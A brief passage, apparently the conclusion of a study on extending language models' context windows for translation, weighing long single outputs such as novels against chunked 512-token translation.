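Repairing the model is worth the effort when a task needs one long output, for example to keep a novel's names and style consistent. Position training is unlikely to be enough without practice at translations of that length. If the text can be translated in chunks, extending the window may be unnecessary or harmful. A 512-token chunk, its context and its translation already fit in every model's original window in these experiments, and extension may make the model worse at translating short texts.
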